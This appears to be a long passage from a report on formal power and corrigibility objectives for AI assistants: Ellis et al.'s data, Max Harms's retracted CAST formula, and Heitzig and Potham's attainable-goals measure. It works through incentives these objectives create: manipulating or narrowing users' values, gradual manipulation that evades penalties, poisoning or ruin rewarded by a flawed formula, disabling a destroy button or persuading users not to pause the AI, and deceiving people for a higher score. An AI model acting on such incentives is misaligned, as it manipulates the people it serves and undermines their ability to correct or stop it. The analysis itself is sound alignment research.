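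Ellis and colleagues used recorded programs written by a language model rather than by people, with one attempted solution for each of 4,138 problems from a programming competition site. "Predictable" therefore means predictable for a model writing competition code, which may be a poor guide to what a particular programmer would write. Using the model's solutions doesn't bring back the incentive, because they were finished before the assistant's training began.

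Using recorded data removes the reward for influencing people, but the assistant can still influence them once they start using it. It offers the most conventional continuation, and a programmer who would have written something unusual may accept it because it is there. Experiments have found that writing assistants can shift their users' opinions.

Training on live interaction would restore the assistant's reward for changing the programmer's behaviour, because its suggestions would affect what she did next, and her later behaviour would affect the score. If the developers rewarded effective empowerment over many steps, the assistant would gain by making her harder to predict, perhaps by leading her into designs where she had no settled habits. Rewarding accepted suggestions would instead give it a reason to make her more predictable, since people with conventional tastes accept conventional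 code.

Developers could also restore the influence gradually by retraining the assistant on programs that people wrote with its help. Suppose 85% of programmers would handle some step in the usual way and 15% would do something else. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant writes the usual version. If half of the minority accept it each time, and each new round of training data records their choices as what programmers want, the minority shrinks to 7.5%, then 3.75%, then less than 2%. Programmers may then lose the next decision too. If 90% of them make the same choice there, the combined probability was originally 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77, so the assistant stopped before that decision. After three rounds the combined probability is about 0.88, so the assistant writes both steps without stopping.

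No single round rewards the assistant for this narrowing, because each round treats its data as fixed. But a company that compares successive versions and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate would select for the narrowing.

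## Max Harms's measure of power over counterfactual values

An assistant scored on effective empowerment gets a higher score when a person's wants become more varied, because a predictable person counts as powerless under that measure. In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of power meant to avoid this incentive. He withdrew it in November 2025 after finding that it rewarded something much worse.

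The measure is part of a larger proposal that Harms (2024) set out in *0. CAST*, a year before his paper with Potham. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", and it proposes that an AI system's only aim should be to empower one person, its principal, to correct it. Harms told Shapira in *AI Corrigibility Debate* that a good human personal assistant comes close to this. Even a very capable assistant brings decisions back to her employer, along with any facts the employer may not know.

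Harms, who posts online as Raelifin, thinks the seemingly simpler aim of helping people get what they want gives an AI the familiar incentive to make them want something easy to supply. If the designers add that the AI must not manipulate its principal, he expects them to end up with either corrigibility or something considerably more complicated.

### Comparing a person's choice with a random one

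Harms represents a person's values as a score for every outcome, from −100 to 100. He first considered measuring her power by how much better things turn out, by her values, when she acts than when she does nothing. He gave this up because of a case in which an AI reads her body language and, as soon as she does anything, rearranges the world to suit her. She gets what she wants, but which action she takes makes no difference, so she has no power in the ordinary sense.

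He therefore compares her action with the action she would have taken if she had held other values:

power(*v*) = E[*v*(outcome) if her action comes from *v*] − E[*v*(outcome) if her action comes from *v*′]

Here *v* is a set of values she might have, *v*′ is another set drawn at random from a distribution Q, and E means the expected score. Both terms measure the outcome by *v*, so the difference is how much better the expected outcome is, by the standards of *v*, when her action comes from *v* rather than *v*′.

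An AI might also learn her values without waiting for her to act, as in the body-language case. Harms handles this by having everything that responds directly to her values respond to *v*′ in both terms, so only her action differs between them. He calls the result for one set of values "local power" and averages it over values drawn from Q to get her power in a given situation.

His example is a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. She rates broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Under Q, her rating of each dish is a random whole number from −100 to 100.

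| Servants | Expected score if she orders by her own values | Expected score if she orders by random values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and serve the favourite they read from her body language | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

Random values make each dish equally likely to be the favourite, so the middle column is the average of −50, 10 and 80. In practice, the servants in the last row bring her pizza every night. They still give her no power, because in both terms they respond to the random values that her body language shows, and her order has no effect. An assistant scored on attainable utility would prefer them to the obedient servants, because pizza every night is worth 80 to her, while the obedient servants' meals are worth 70 on average.

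The measure also improves on channel capacity in one of the earlier examples. Suppose the four doors always open, the person gets a score of 1 for the room she wants and 0 for any other, and Q gives each door equal weight. Her own choice always gets her the right room and a random choice does so a quarter of the time, so her power is 0.75. If an assistant secretly shuffles the signs, her own choice does no better than a random one, so her power falls to zero, although her channel capacity is still 2 bits.

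### Why random values raise the score

Harms considered letting Q describe what the person probably values, given everything the assistant knows about her, but found that this would reward the assistant for changing her values.

If the assistant is certain of her values, every draw of *v*′ gives *v* again, so the two terms are equal and her power is zero however well the servants obey. Harms describes this as a fatalistic view of her, in which her choices no longer count as resulting from her values because she could not have had any others. If the assistant makes her values less predictable, the second term starts to include orders she would not have placed, and her power rises.

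Harms makes the general point without figures: when her power is positive, adding randomness to the distribution of her values raises it further. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows by how much. Let Q put weight *q* on the queen's present values and spread the rest as before. With servants who always bring what she orders, the second term becomes 70*q* + 13.3(1 − *q*), so

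power ≈ 56.7 × (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.9 her power is 5.7, and at *q* = 0.5 it is 28.3. With the servants who get it right 70% of the time, her power is 31.2 × (1 − *q*). Suppose an assistant starts with those servants and with *q* at 0.9. Training them to be perfect raises her power by about 2.6. Leaving them alone and unsettling her until *q* is 0.5 raises it by about 12.5, nearly five times as much. The assistant's gain from serving her well also shrinks as it gets to know her better.

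Harms notes that the incentive reverses if the servants tend to bring her what she dislikes. Her power is then negative, and the assistant can bring it closer to zero by making her values more certain. Under this choice of Q, the assistant therefore gains by making people's values less certain when they are doing well and more certain when they are doing badly.

Harms calls an AI designed to randomize people's values "a really bad idea", and his remedy is to fix Q in advance. Q would give more weight to simple values, those that take less information to describe. Equal weights would work for three dishes, but not for the infinitely many possible sets of values in most situations. He admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but it serves its purpose as long as nothing the assistant does can change Q.

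The example of the four doors shows the effect, assuming they stick as they did originally. If a door has weight *w* under Q and opens with probability *o*, it adds *w* × (1 − *w*) × *o* to the person's power.

| What the assistant does | Q follows her actual wants | Q gives the four doors equal weight permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.348 | 0.600 |
| Repairs door A | 0.432 | 0.675 |
| Makes her want only B | 0 | 0.600 |
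| Makes her want all four equally | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Makes her want only A | 0 | 0.600 |

When Q changes with her wants, making those wants equal adds 0.252 to the measure of power, three times what the repair adds. Only the repair increases the measure when Q is fixed.

As with channel capacity, the score no longer reflects which repairs matter most to her. Giving simple values more weight makes this worse for anyone with unusual tastes. If someone wants door A only on mornings after a quarrel, that want takes longer to describe, so it gets little weight and the assistant has little reason to keep that option open for her.

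The fixed distribution also gives the assistant no reason to leave her wants alone. Harms says that if the assistant can increase the principal's power by entirely reshaping her values, it will. Suppose the assistant can repair door A sooner if she stays away from the door. The easiest way to keep her away may be to talk her out of wanting A, which would not lower the score.

### Penalizing changes in values

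To discourage such changes, Harms adds a comparison with the null policy, under which the AI does nothing. He defines empowerment as the gain in expected power relative to that baseline:

empowerment(π) = expected power under policy π − expected power under the null policy

He then multiplies this by the similarity between the values she is likely to have under the two policies:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × similarity(values under π, values under the null policy)

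Similarity runs from 0, when the two distributions have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. One version he suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here D is the average of ln(*p*/*p*₀) over the wants she has under π, where *p* is a want's probability under π and *p*₀ is its probability under the null policy.

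Harms also gives a separate formula for manipulation:

manipulation(π) = [1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))] / similarity − 1

This is zero if the AI neither reduces her power nor changes her values, and it rises if it does either.

In the four-door example, with Q fixed, repairing door A is worth 0.075. The table shows what happens if the assistant repairs it and also changes what she wants.

| Besides repairing door A, the assistant | Similarity | Corrigibility |
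|---|---|---|
| leaves her wants alone | 1 | 0.075 |
| makes her want only A | 0.70 | 0.053 |
| makes her want all four equally | 0.65 | 0.049 |
| makes her want only B | 0.10 | 0.0075 |

The assistant gets a heavy penalty for making her want something she seldom wanted before, but a much lighter one for making her want only A, because she already wanted A on most days. Entrenching someone's main interest until she has no others is therefore one of the more lightly penalized kinds of manipulation.

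Harms multiplied the two factors instead of adding them because he could not say how much change in values a unit of power should be worth. But multiplying still sets an exchange rate, under which making her want only A is worthwhile if it lets the assistant give her at least 43% more power. If the assistant can't increase her power at all, manipulating her gets a score of zero, the same as doing nothing.

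### Growth, protection and short steps

Harms called his similarity factor "perhaps overly" simple and listed several of its faults. It penalizes a conversation about the history of philosophy that changes the person's mind, even if she wanted to be challenged. It could also lead the assistant to undo what she has learned. Suppose she stops wanting door A because the assistant has truthfully told her about the damp cellar behind it. Under the null policy she would still want door A, so the assistant would raise its score by getting her to forget the cellar.

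A reader added that the factor stops an AI from protecting people against other manipulators, perhaps even when they ask for protection. If a cult would have recruited a person in the AI's absence, keeping her out of it counts as changing her values. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI could not even let her use a general tool it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced her.

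The null policy causes a stranger problem over long periods. If an AI did nothing, its owner would probably switch it off and build another. If that second AI would have gradually changed her values, the first AI has a reason to change them in the same way, so that they match what they would have been if it had done nothing.

Harms replied that the comparison should cover only one short step. He imagines an AI with a quantum coin that gives it a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of doing nothing for that minute. The baseline is what its principal would value if the AI did nothing for the current minute. One idle minute barely affects anyone's values, so the baseline is roughly her present values. An AI judged this way could build her a fortress when she asked for one, even if her values years later were very different from what they would have been without the fortress.

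This does answer the objection about protection, but it also leaves slow manipulation almost unpenalized. The following example is not from Harms. Suppose an assistant reduces the share of days on which the person wants door A from 70% to 10% and spreads the difference evenly over the other doors. If it does this in a single step, similarity is 0.45. If it takes 600 steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and the comparison covers one step at a time, similarity never falls below 0.99999. For small changes, the penalty shrinks with the square of the change, so dividing a large change into many small ones nearly eliminates the penalty. The fixed distribution still gives the assistant no direct reward for changing what the person wants. But the similarity factor was there to deter manipulation that is rewarded in some other way, and it would hardly deter manipulation this gradual.

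Short steps do help with another difficulty that arises when the AI counts every moment of the principal's life equally. Since Q is fixed, the AI treats her future values as completely open, whatever it has learned about her. It may then refuse to spend resources on what she wants today, in case she wants something else later. It may even refuse to shut down, because her later self would lose a powerful servant. It may also keep obeying an old command she has taken back. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present, as the AI judges it from clocks and memory. He thought some weight on nearby moments might be useful, but did not settle the details.

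Another reader proposed that each instruction should come with an allowance for influence. Teaching someone philosophy normally changes some of her opinions, so the AI could aim for the amount of influence typical of such lessons, without avoiding influence altogether or choosing its explanations to push her further. Harms liked the idea, but worried that a propagandist could pay AI systems to brainwash their principals, and that an AI might use its whole allowance to do so. The reader answered that both the kind and the amount of influence should be typical, and that the AI should report the offer to its principal instead of deciding for her. An insurance company that pays someone to quit smoking is also paying to change what he wants, and he may be glad of it.

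Harms doubts that it would be safe to have the AI follow the principal's present wishes about her own future values, even though most people would presumably wish not to be manipulated. On Monday, for example, he wants to be someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but he does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make that happen. An AI that acts on its estimate of what he wants might do it anyway. He thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and not act on the wish, even if his mistrust is unjustified.

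These exchanges reflect a disagreement about what a power objective can achieve. One reader had long doubted that corrigibility would make it unnecessary to understand human values. Harms's earlier posts had sounded optimistic, so the reader was disappointed to find that the formula depends on measuring changes in those values. Harms conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of the principal's values to avoid disturbing them. He still saw an advantage, because its designers would not have to supply a correct account of those values beforehand. That seems right, but the advantage is smaller than it first appeared. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* makes a similar complaint about the whole family of proposals, which is that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish advising people from manipulating them.

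### Steering the order to pizza

An assistant could leave a person's values alone and influence only what she does, for example by getting her to give orders that are easier to carry out. A reader asked why the AI wouldn't get Alice to order pizza every time if pizza is the easiest dish to provide.

Harms answered with a short calculation. Suppose the AI has arranged things so that she says "Pizza, please!" whatever she values. Her action is then the same in both terms of the formula, so the outcomes are the same and subtracting one term from the other gives zero. She has no power by this measure because her power depends on her values affecting her actions.

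The result also holds for partial pressure. Suppose the servants always bring what she orders, and the AI pressures her just enough that on half of all nights she orders pizza regardless of her values. Her power falls by half, from 56.7 to 28.3. But she eats pizza more often, on 95% of nights instead of 90%, and since she likes pizza, her attainable utility rises from 70 to 75. Harms's measure is better here than attainable utility because attainable utility would reward the pressure.

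For the same reason, the AI has an incentive to help people express themselves. If the queen could not speak the servants' language, teaching it to her would make her orders depend more closely on her values and so raise her power. But the calculation does not cover changes to the values themselves. If an AI got Alice to love pizza above everything else and then let her order freely, the score would not change, except through the similarity factor.

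### How the subtracted term rewards ruin

Harms warned in 2024 that the formula was "assuredly wrong". He had already noticed one worrying feature of it. The subtracted term is the expected score when the action comes from other values, so the AI can raise the principal's power by lowering that score. For example, the servants could destroy the kitchen's supply of cake whenever someone orders pizza. For a person who loves cake, an order that came from a pizza lover's values would then turn out even worse, so the formula would credit her with more power. Harms said this probably needed more thought.

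In November 2025 he described a much more serious flaw. To explain it, he assumed that a person's action reveals the values behind it completely and that the AI can bring about any outcome. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) for the outcome that the AI chooses when the person has values *x* and her action expresses values *y*. Her power is then the average, over random *v* and *v*′, of

*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′)).

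In the first part, her action matches her values only if the two draws coincide, while in the second part it always does. Harms had assumed that the AI would do best by obeying her action in both parts. But an AI that can tell what she values by some other means can check whether her action matches her values. It gets the highest score by obeying her when they don't match and doing something terrible when they do. If the two draws coincide, the parts cancel out, so doing something terrible in that case doesn't lower the AI's score.

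Real people generally act on their own values, so outside the calculation the AI would hardly ever obey and would usually do something terrible.

The queen's dinner illustrates this, using numbers that are not in Harms's account. Suppose she now always orders her favourite, and the servants can read her values from her face. There is also a poisoned dish that everyone rates at −100 and nobody ever orders. Servants who always obey give her a power of 80 − 13.3 = 66.7. Now suppose the servants obey only when her order differs from what her face shows, and serve poison when the two agree. In the first term, she orders pizza while her face shows random values. Those values favour another dish two-thirds of the time, and then she gets pizza. The rest of the time she gets poison, so the average is 20. In the second term, her order and her face always agree, so the score is −100. Her power is therefore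 20 − (−100) = 120, nearly twice what the obedient servants give her, even though in practice these servants give her poison every night.

The AI can choose outcomes that are bad by most values under Q, though it can't target what one particular person hates most, because it sees only *v*′ in the second term. Harms concluded that his formula gave an AI reason to take over the Earth and ruin as much of the universe as it could, possibly including torture. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, since the AI can do it all without changing anyone's values.

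Harms found the flaw seventeen months after publication, while working through a small problem from a reader. None of the researchers who read the proposal seems to have noticed it, though he adds that few had checked the mathematics. The overview in *0. CAST* now includes a note that the attempted formalism "failed catastrophically". He still considers corrigibility the least bad target for a powerful AI, but thinks it wiser not to build such an AI yet.

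### Attempts to repair the formula

The simplest fix is to drop the subtracted term and maximize the expected score when the action comes from *v*. This removes the reward for ruin, but the formula no longer measures power. Suppose the kitchen can make a stew that everyone rates at 90. Servants who bring stew every night, whatever the queen orders, give her no power under the original formula. Under the new one they score 90, while servants who bring the pizza she asks for score 80.

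Harms's own worry is about unclear instructions. If a person's words could express several values, the AI gets the highest expected score by serving the ones Q weights most heavily, which are the typical or simple ones. Suppose she asks the assistant to "do something about door A", which might mean repairing it or bricking it up. If Q gives three times as much weight to people who want more doors as to people who want fewer, and both groups care equally about the outcome, the assistant repairs it, even if she has complained about the draught for years, because Q does not depend on what the assistant knows about her. If gathering resources would serve most values, though for different purposes, the AI might keep gathering them until she made herself clear. It would at least have a reason to give her better ways to say what she means.

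This repair still does not reward the assistant for changing her wants, because Q stays fixed. But where her instructions are vague, it favours people whose wants are common and easy to describe.

Harms's other repair keeps the subtracted term but adds a third random draw, *v*\*. In that term the person's action comes from *v*′ while her face shows *v*\*, so her action no longer has to match her values in either term. In the dinner example, the poisoning servants would now score 44.4, against 66.7 for the obedient ones. Harms believes this would stop the AI from gaining by reading the person's values directly. He disliked the repair because it makes the formula even more complicated, still subtracts a term that depends on human values, and doesn't clearly express what power is. The servants could also still gain by destroying the cake. He abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary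 tale.

One reader suggested halving the subtracted term. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, this would halve the reward for ruin without removing it. Another suggested replacing Q with a distribution learned from people's actual short-term goals. Vague instructions would then be less of a problem, because the AI would rely on common human goals instead of simple ones. But the distribution would have to stay fixed after the AI had learned it. If the developers kept updating it from the people the AI was serving, the AI could change it by changing them, and the reward for random values would return.

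### Work on corrigibility since the proposal

Nobody appears to have trained a system on the formula. Potham and Harms came closest in June 2025, five months before the retraction. They proposed several training methods to try, including one that would design a formal measure of corrigibility, with reference to Harms's earlier work, and reward AI agents for maximizing it with simulated principals. The successful runs would then become training examples for language models. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively no one was working on corrigibility full-time.

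Nayebi (2026) takes another approach to formal corrigibility. It starts from five requirements that Nate Soares and others published in 2015, one of which is that the agent shuts down when asked. Harms had criticized the 2015 work for treating such requirements separately, because he thinks they depend on one another. He compares the method to growing an animal's organs one by one and then stitching them together.

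Even in 2024, Harms did not want anyone to base an AI's training mainly on his formula. Developers could only approximate it for a realistic system. He thought it would be better to train the system to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, partly because he trusted people's ability to recognize a bad example more than his own ability to write a good equation.

This leaves the developers to decide which examples count as manipulation. One reader feared that the examples would mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation, so that what the AI learned would depend on luck. Harms agreed that the examples would be mixed at first. He would start with a few familiar tasks, try to identify everything that would count as manipulation in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. The developers would then allow it to do more, one kind of task at a time.

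## Heitzig and Potham's count of attainable goals

Harms fixed his distribution of values in advance, so an assistant gained nothing directly by changing what a person values, but the term he subtracted gave the assistant a reason to cause ruin. Heitzig and Potham also score a person on a range of goals that doesn't depend on what she wants, but they subtract nothing. Their measure adds up her chances of attaining each goal she might have, so it rises only if at least one of those goals becomes more attainable.

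Jobst Heitzig is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham is the independent researcher who wrote the corrigibility paper with Harms. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they chose most of their formulas to suit a list of properties they wanted. Their August 2026 version starts from axioms, conditions any acceptable measure should meet, and proves which formulas meet them.

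### From chances to bits

A goal here is a set of situations in which the person has what she wants, such as all those in which she is in the room behind door A. Her capability for a goal *g* in a situation *s* is

C(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *g* already holds in *s*, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C one step later.

An outcome counts 0 if everything ends without her attaining the goal. Because γ is just below 1, C is her chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. At γ = 0.99, a goal she is certain to attain in ten steps counts 0.90. The chance depends on her goal-conditioned policy, including her mistakes, and on what other people and the assistant do.

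Her power is then

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ, summed over all the goals she might have.

The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more than chancy ones. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Suppose one traveller can choose between two trains that go to different known towns, and another can choose between two buses, each of which goes to one of two towns at random. The first can reach two towns for certain, and the second can reach each of four towns with probability 1/2. Without the exponent, the probabilities would sum to 2 for both travellers. With an exponent of 2, the first traveller has 1 bit of power and the second has none.

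In the four-door example, if getting into each of the four rooms is a separate goal and delay is not discounted, the score starts at log₂(0.25 + 3 × 0.81), or about 1.42 bits. Repairing door A raises it to about 1.70 bits.

Part of the argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits of power, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0. If a lottery picks one of the four outcomes and the person has no influence over it, an exponent of 2 gives her −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. The logarithm makes power add up across unconnected parts of life, so a person with 2 bits at work and 3 at home has 5 in all.

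### Several people and long futures

The assistant may affect many people, so the objective combines their scores:

P(*s*) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over the people.

A larger ξ protects the least powerful more. The 2025 version sets ξ to 1, and the later one leaves it open. When ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away the other's last bit. When ξ is 2, this is true even if three others, who also start with 1 bit each, gain without limit.

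To combine different times, the objective sums 2^(−η × P) over future steps, discounting later ones, and a larger total gives a worse score. A period of low power therefore lowers the score more than an equally long period of high power raises it. Another parameter, added in 2026, makes the assistant avoid gambles with people's power. None of this changes which action scores highest with one person and one day, so the four-door figures need only the formula for individual power.

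The assistant favours actions with higher long-term scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which full maximization might ruin.

### Where the count and channel capacity part

Channel capacity also ignores what a person wants. Heitzig and Potham prove that their score is at least as high as capacity for a single choice if three conditions hold:

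- each possible outcome counts as a separate goal;
- the exponent ζ is 1;
- the person is fully rational, meaning that she always takes the action most likely to attain her goal.

To check this on the four doors, we have to count ending the day in the corridor as a fifth goal. Her best way to attain it is to try A, which sticks half the time. The chances add up to 0.5 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.7, so the score is 1.89 bits, which is above the capacity of 1.69 bits. For larger exponents, the score is at least as high as a reduced capacity, whose formula subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty left about the outcome once her action is known.

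The third condition matters most because real people fall short of it. For example, shuffling the signs on four perfectly reliable doors leaves her capacity at 2 bits but, with an exponent of 2, lowers her count of attainable goals to −2 bits. The score therefore penalizes options she can't use, while capacity counts them in full.

### Why actual wants drop out

The sum covers a fixed set of goals, regardless of which ones the person has. If the assistant makes her want only B, her chance of getting through A *if she wanted to* is still 50%, the other terms don't change either, and the score stays at 1.42 bits. The score is also unchanged if the assistant makes her want only A, or all four doors equally. Economists' proposals to weight a person's options by preferences she might have work the same way, provided the weights stay fixed.

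Her wants could still affect the count through the assistant's forecast of what she will do, as they did when an assistant added up channel capacity over several mornings and gained by talking her out of dinner. The 2025 version prevents this too. When the assistant predicts what people will do, it draws their goals afresh at random, with every goal equally likely, so it would make the same forecast for a gourmet as for someone indifferent to food.

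Heitzig and Potham use an example to show how an assistant that knows this little about a person can still be useful to her. The assistant can perform task A or task B, and the person can press either of two buttons. If the assistant simply performs A, she can attain only one of two possible goals, and her power is 0 bits. If it reacts to the buttons without telling her what they do, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits itself to obeying them, a rational person's power is 1 bit. The assistant thus has a reason to take clear orders and keep its word, even though it never estimates what she will order.

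They also trained a simulated robot on a small grid, where a locked door blocked the person's way to her goal. The robot did not know her goal, and every open cell counted as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This is encouraging as a proof of concept, but the robot could not talk, so the experiment did not test persuasion. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves them to a companion paper on larger systems, which does not seem to have appeared. Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the approach fail, but nobody seems to have published any.

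The formula's indifference to what people want also depends on several inputs that it takes as given.

### Who writes the list of goals

The axioms' only requirement for the set of possible goals is that every situation satisfy at least one of them, so the designers have to decide how finely to divide goals up. Suppose their list has one entry each for the rooms behind A, C and D, but 20 for the room behind B, such as sitting by its window or reading at its desk, all attainable whenever B opens. Raising the chance that B opens from 90% to 99% would then add 0.25 bits, while repairing door A would add only 0.04. With one entry per room, the repair would add 0.27 bits and the improvement to B would add 0.09.

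Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separate list of goals can distort the score through "misspecification and manipulation", because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They suggest a version without a list, in which every situation in the assistant's model of the world is a possible goal. If that model is a branching tree, the sum for a situation is 1, because the person is already there, plus the sums for the situations that can follow it, each reduced according to how reliably the person could get there.

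This replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate situation. A model that distinguishes every chair in room B has the same bias as the list with 20 entries. The approach also gives more weight to any door that leads to many other places. If room B has ten more doors that always open, getting into B counts eleven times as much as getting into a room with no other exit, before any discount for delay.

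The list could also come from a language model, which would supply goals that people in general have. Heitzig and Potham like this because it requires no data about any particular person. However, the list could gradually come to depend again on what people actually want, which neither paper discusses. If millions of people talk to assistants every day and later models learn the list from what those people write, goals that the assistants have talked people out of may eventually disappear from it. No assistant would gain from this while its own list stayed fixed, but a developer who kept whichever new list gave the highest scores would be selecting for goals that are easy to attain.

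### Fitting the world to limited people

Because the goal-conditioned policy includes a person's mistakes, more options can mean less power. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options an assistant should offer someone if each option serves a different goal. They assume a standard model of imperfect choice, in which she picks the option she wants e^β times as often as any particular other one. Her power is greatest when the number of options is about

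(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

Suppose she picks the option she wants five times as often as each alternative. With an exponent of 2, she has the most power with four options, where she gets what she wants 62.5% of the time and has 0.64 bits. With ten options she succeeds only 36% of the time and has 0.35 bits, less than the 0.47 she would have with two. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as it could.

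The same reasoning gives the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99, asking once before acting raises her capability for the goal from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the delay and the extra chances of a slip outweigh the errors it catches. (The 2025 version recommended asking twice, because its calculation left out the delay in the first round.)

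In both cases the assistant adapts the world to her limitations and leaves her unchanged. This seems an advantage over measures that assume people always choose perfectly, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how often they make mistakes. An assistant that underestimates someone's ability to choose will offer her too few options, and she may never learn about the others.

### Fitting people to the world

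The assistant can also raise the score by changing how reliably she chooses. In the last example, if she picked the option she wanted eleven times as often as each alternative, the best number of options would rise to ten and her power to 1.60 bits. The 2025 paper models a person as acting partly out of habit and partly by imperfect reasoning, the quality of which can depend on the situation. Heitzig and Potham say this gives the assistant an incentive to choose situations where people are more rational. The 2026 version takes the model of behaviour as an input but offers this one as an example, with the same incentive.

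Much of what the incentive favours is welcome, such as sleep, clear information and better schools. But "rational" here only means effective at pursuing whatever goal a person has. People are less effective when they are grieving, in love or a few glasses of wine into an evening with friends. An assistant scored this way would have a reason to steer them away from all three, although the papers don't mention this.

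The division between goals and habits causes a more serious problem, which follows from the formula but is not discussed by Heitzig and Potham. Suppose the assistant persuades the person to use only door B. If the assistant models this as a new goal, the score stays at 1.42 bits. If it models this as a new habit, which makes her try B whatever her goal is, her chance of getting into the other three rooms drops to zero. The score then falls to −0.30 bits, so the assistant would have a strong reason not to persuade her. Turner's non-obstruction condition had the same ambiguity.

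The ambiguity can also favour manipulation. Suppose the person loves door A, and the model treats her attachment as a habit that takes her there on 30% of days, regardless of her goal. Her chance of reaching each of the other rooms when she wants to is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and her power is 0.53 bits. Removing the attachment would raise her power to 1.42 bits, a gain more than three times as large as the gain from repairing door A in the original example. An outside observer can't easily tell a habit from something a person cares about, since both appear as repeated behaviour. The designers would therefore need to know something about people's real goals, which the approach was meant to avoid.

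### Options that people might use to give up power

The score also depends on how likely people are to take actions that reduce their power. In one example from the 2025 paper, an assistant can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. When she has about 100 attainable goals and the assistant is patient, giving her the pill raises the score only if her chance of taking it at any given step is below about one in a million.

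Heitzig and Potham give a similar analysis of two buttons, one that pauses the assistant and one that destroys it. The assistant will usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to the person. It will usually leave the pause button working unless the person uses it too often. In their numerical example, the person's power is 100 while the assistant is running and 90 while it is paused, and the assistant keeps the pause button if the person would use it less than about one time in eleven.

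In these examples, Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed probability that she uses the option. If the assistant could influence that probability, it would have a reason to. With the same figures and the parameters ξ and η both at 1, suppose she would pause the assistant 15% of the time. Leaving the button in place is then worth as much as a steady power of 99.4. Disabling it is worth 100, so the assistant would disable it. But if the assistant could persuade her to want to pause it only 5% of the time, leaving the button in place would be worth 100.5, so it would earn the most reward by persuading her and leaving the button in place.

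This requires the assistant's forecast of her behaviour to depend on what it tells her. The 2025 version draws goals at random, so the forecast would not change if persuasion changed only her goals. But the 2026 framework explicitly allows the assistant to model how people adapt to its past actions, and a realistic model would need to include this. Persuading someone not to take a coma pill is hardly objectionable, but the same calculation applies if she wants to join a monastery or give away her savings.

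### Making easy goals easier

One of the axioms, reliability preference, requires the score to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Heitzig and Potham defend it by comparing guaranteed outcomes with coin tosses, where it seems sensible. But it also makes the assistant favour goals that are already easy to attain.

With an exponent of 2, raising door B from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 to the sum inside the logarithm, and raising door A from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525. Raising a fifth door from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01, about as much as raising B by half a percentage point. An assistant rewarded this way would give little help to people whose ambitions are barely possible.

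The assistant might even make a hard goal impossible. Suppose it could make doors B, C and D open every time by using parts from door A, which would then never open. The sum would rise from 2.68 to 3, and the score from 1.42 to 1.58 bits. But the person wants A on 70% of days, so she would get through the door she wants on only 30% of days instead of 62%. The unweighted average chance of getting through a door would also fall, from 0.80 to 0.75. A smaller exponent weakens the effect, and at 1.2 the assistant would not take the parts from door A.

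Her wants may well change in this case, even though nobody has tried to change them. A person who can never get through door A has good reason to stop wanting what is behind it, as Elster's fox did with the grapes. The assistant isn't rewarded for her adaptation, but it is a predictable result of maximizing a score that favours reliable goals. If other people then grow up with three perfectly reliable doors and no door A, few of them will want what was behind it.

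### False expectations that help

Heitzig and Potham concede in both versions that their objective can reward deceiving people about one another. The 2025 supplement works through a case with two rational people, each of whom has a single goal and must either cooperate or defect. Their chances of attaining their goals are as follows:

| What the two people do | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
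|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first defects | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only the second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each does best by doing the opposite of what she expects from the other. If both know what to expect, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate to avoid the worst outcome, and each has a 3/4 chance. The score is much higher under this deception because it gives extra weight to whoever has less power. With the exponent at 2 and ξ at 1, combined power is −1.83 bits under the deception and −3.32 bits if only one defects.

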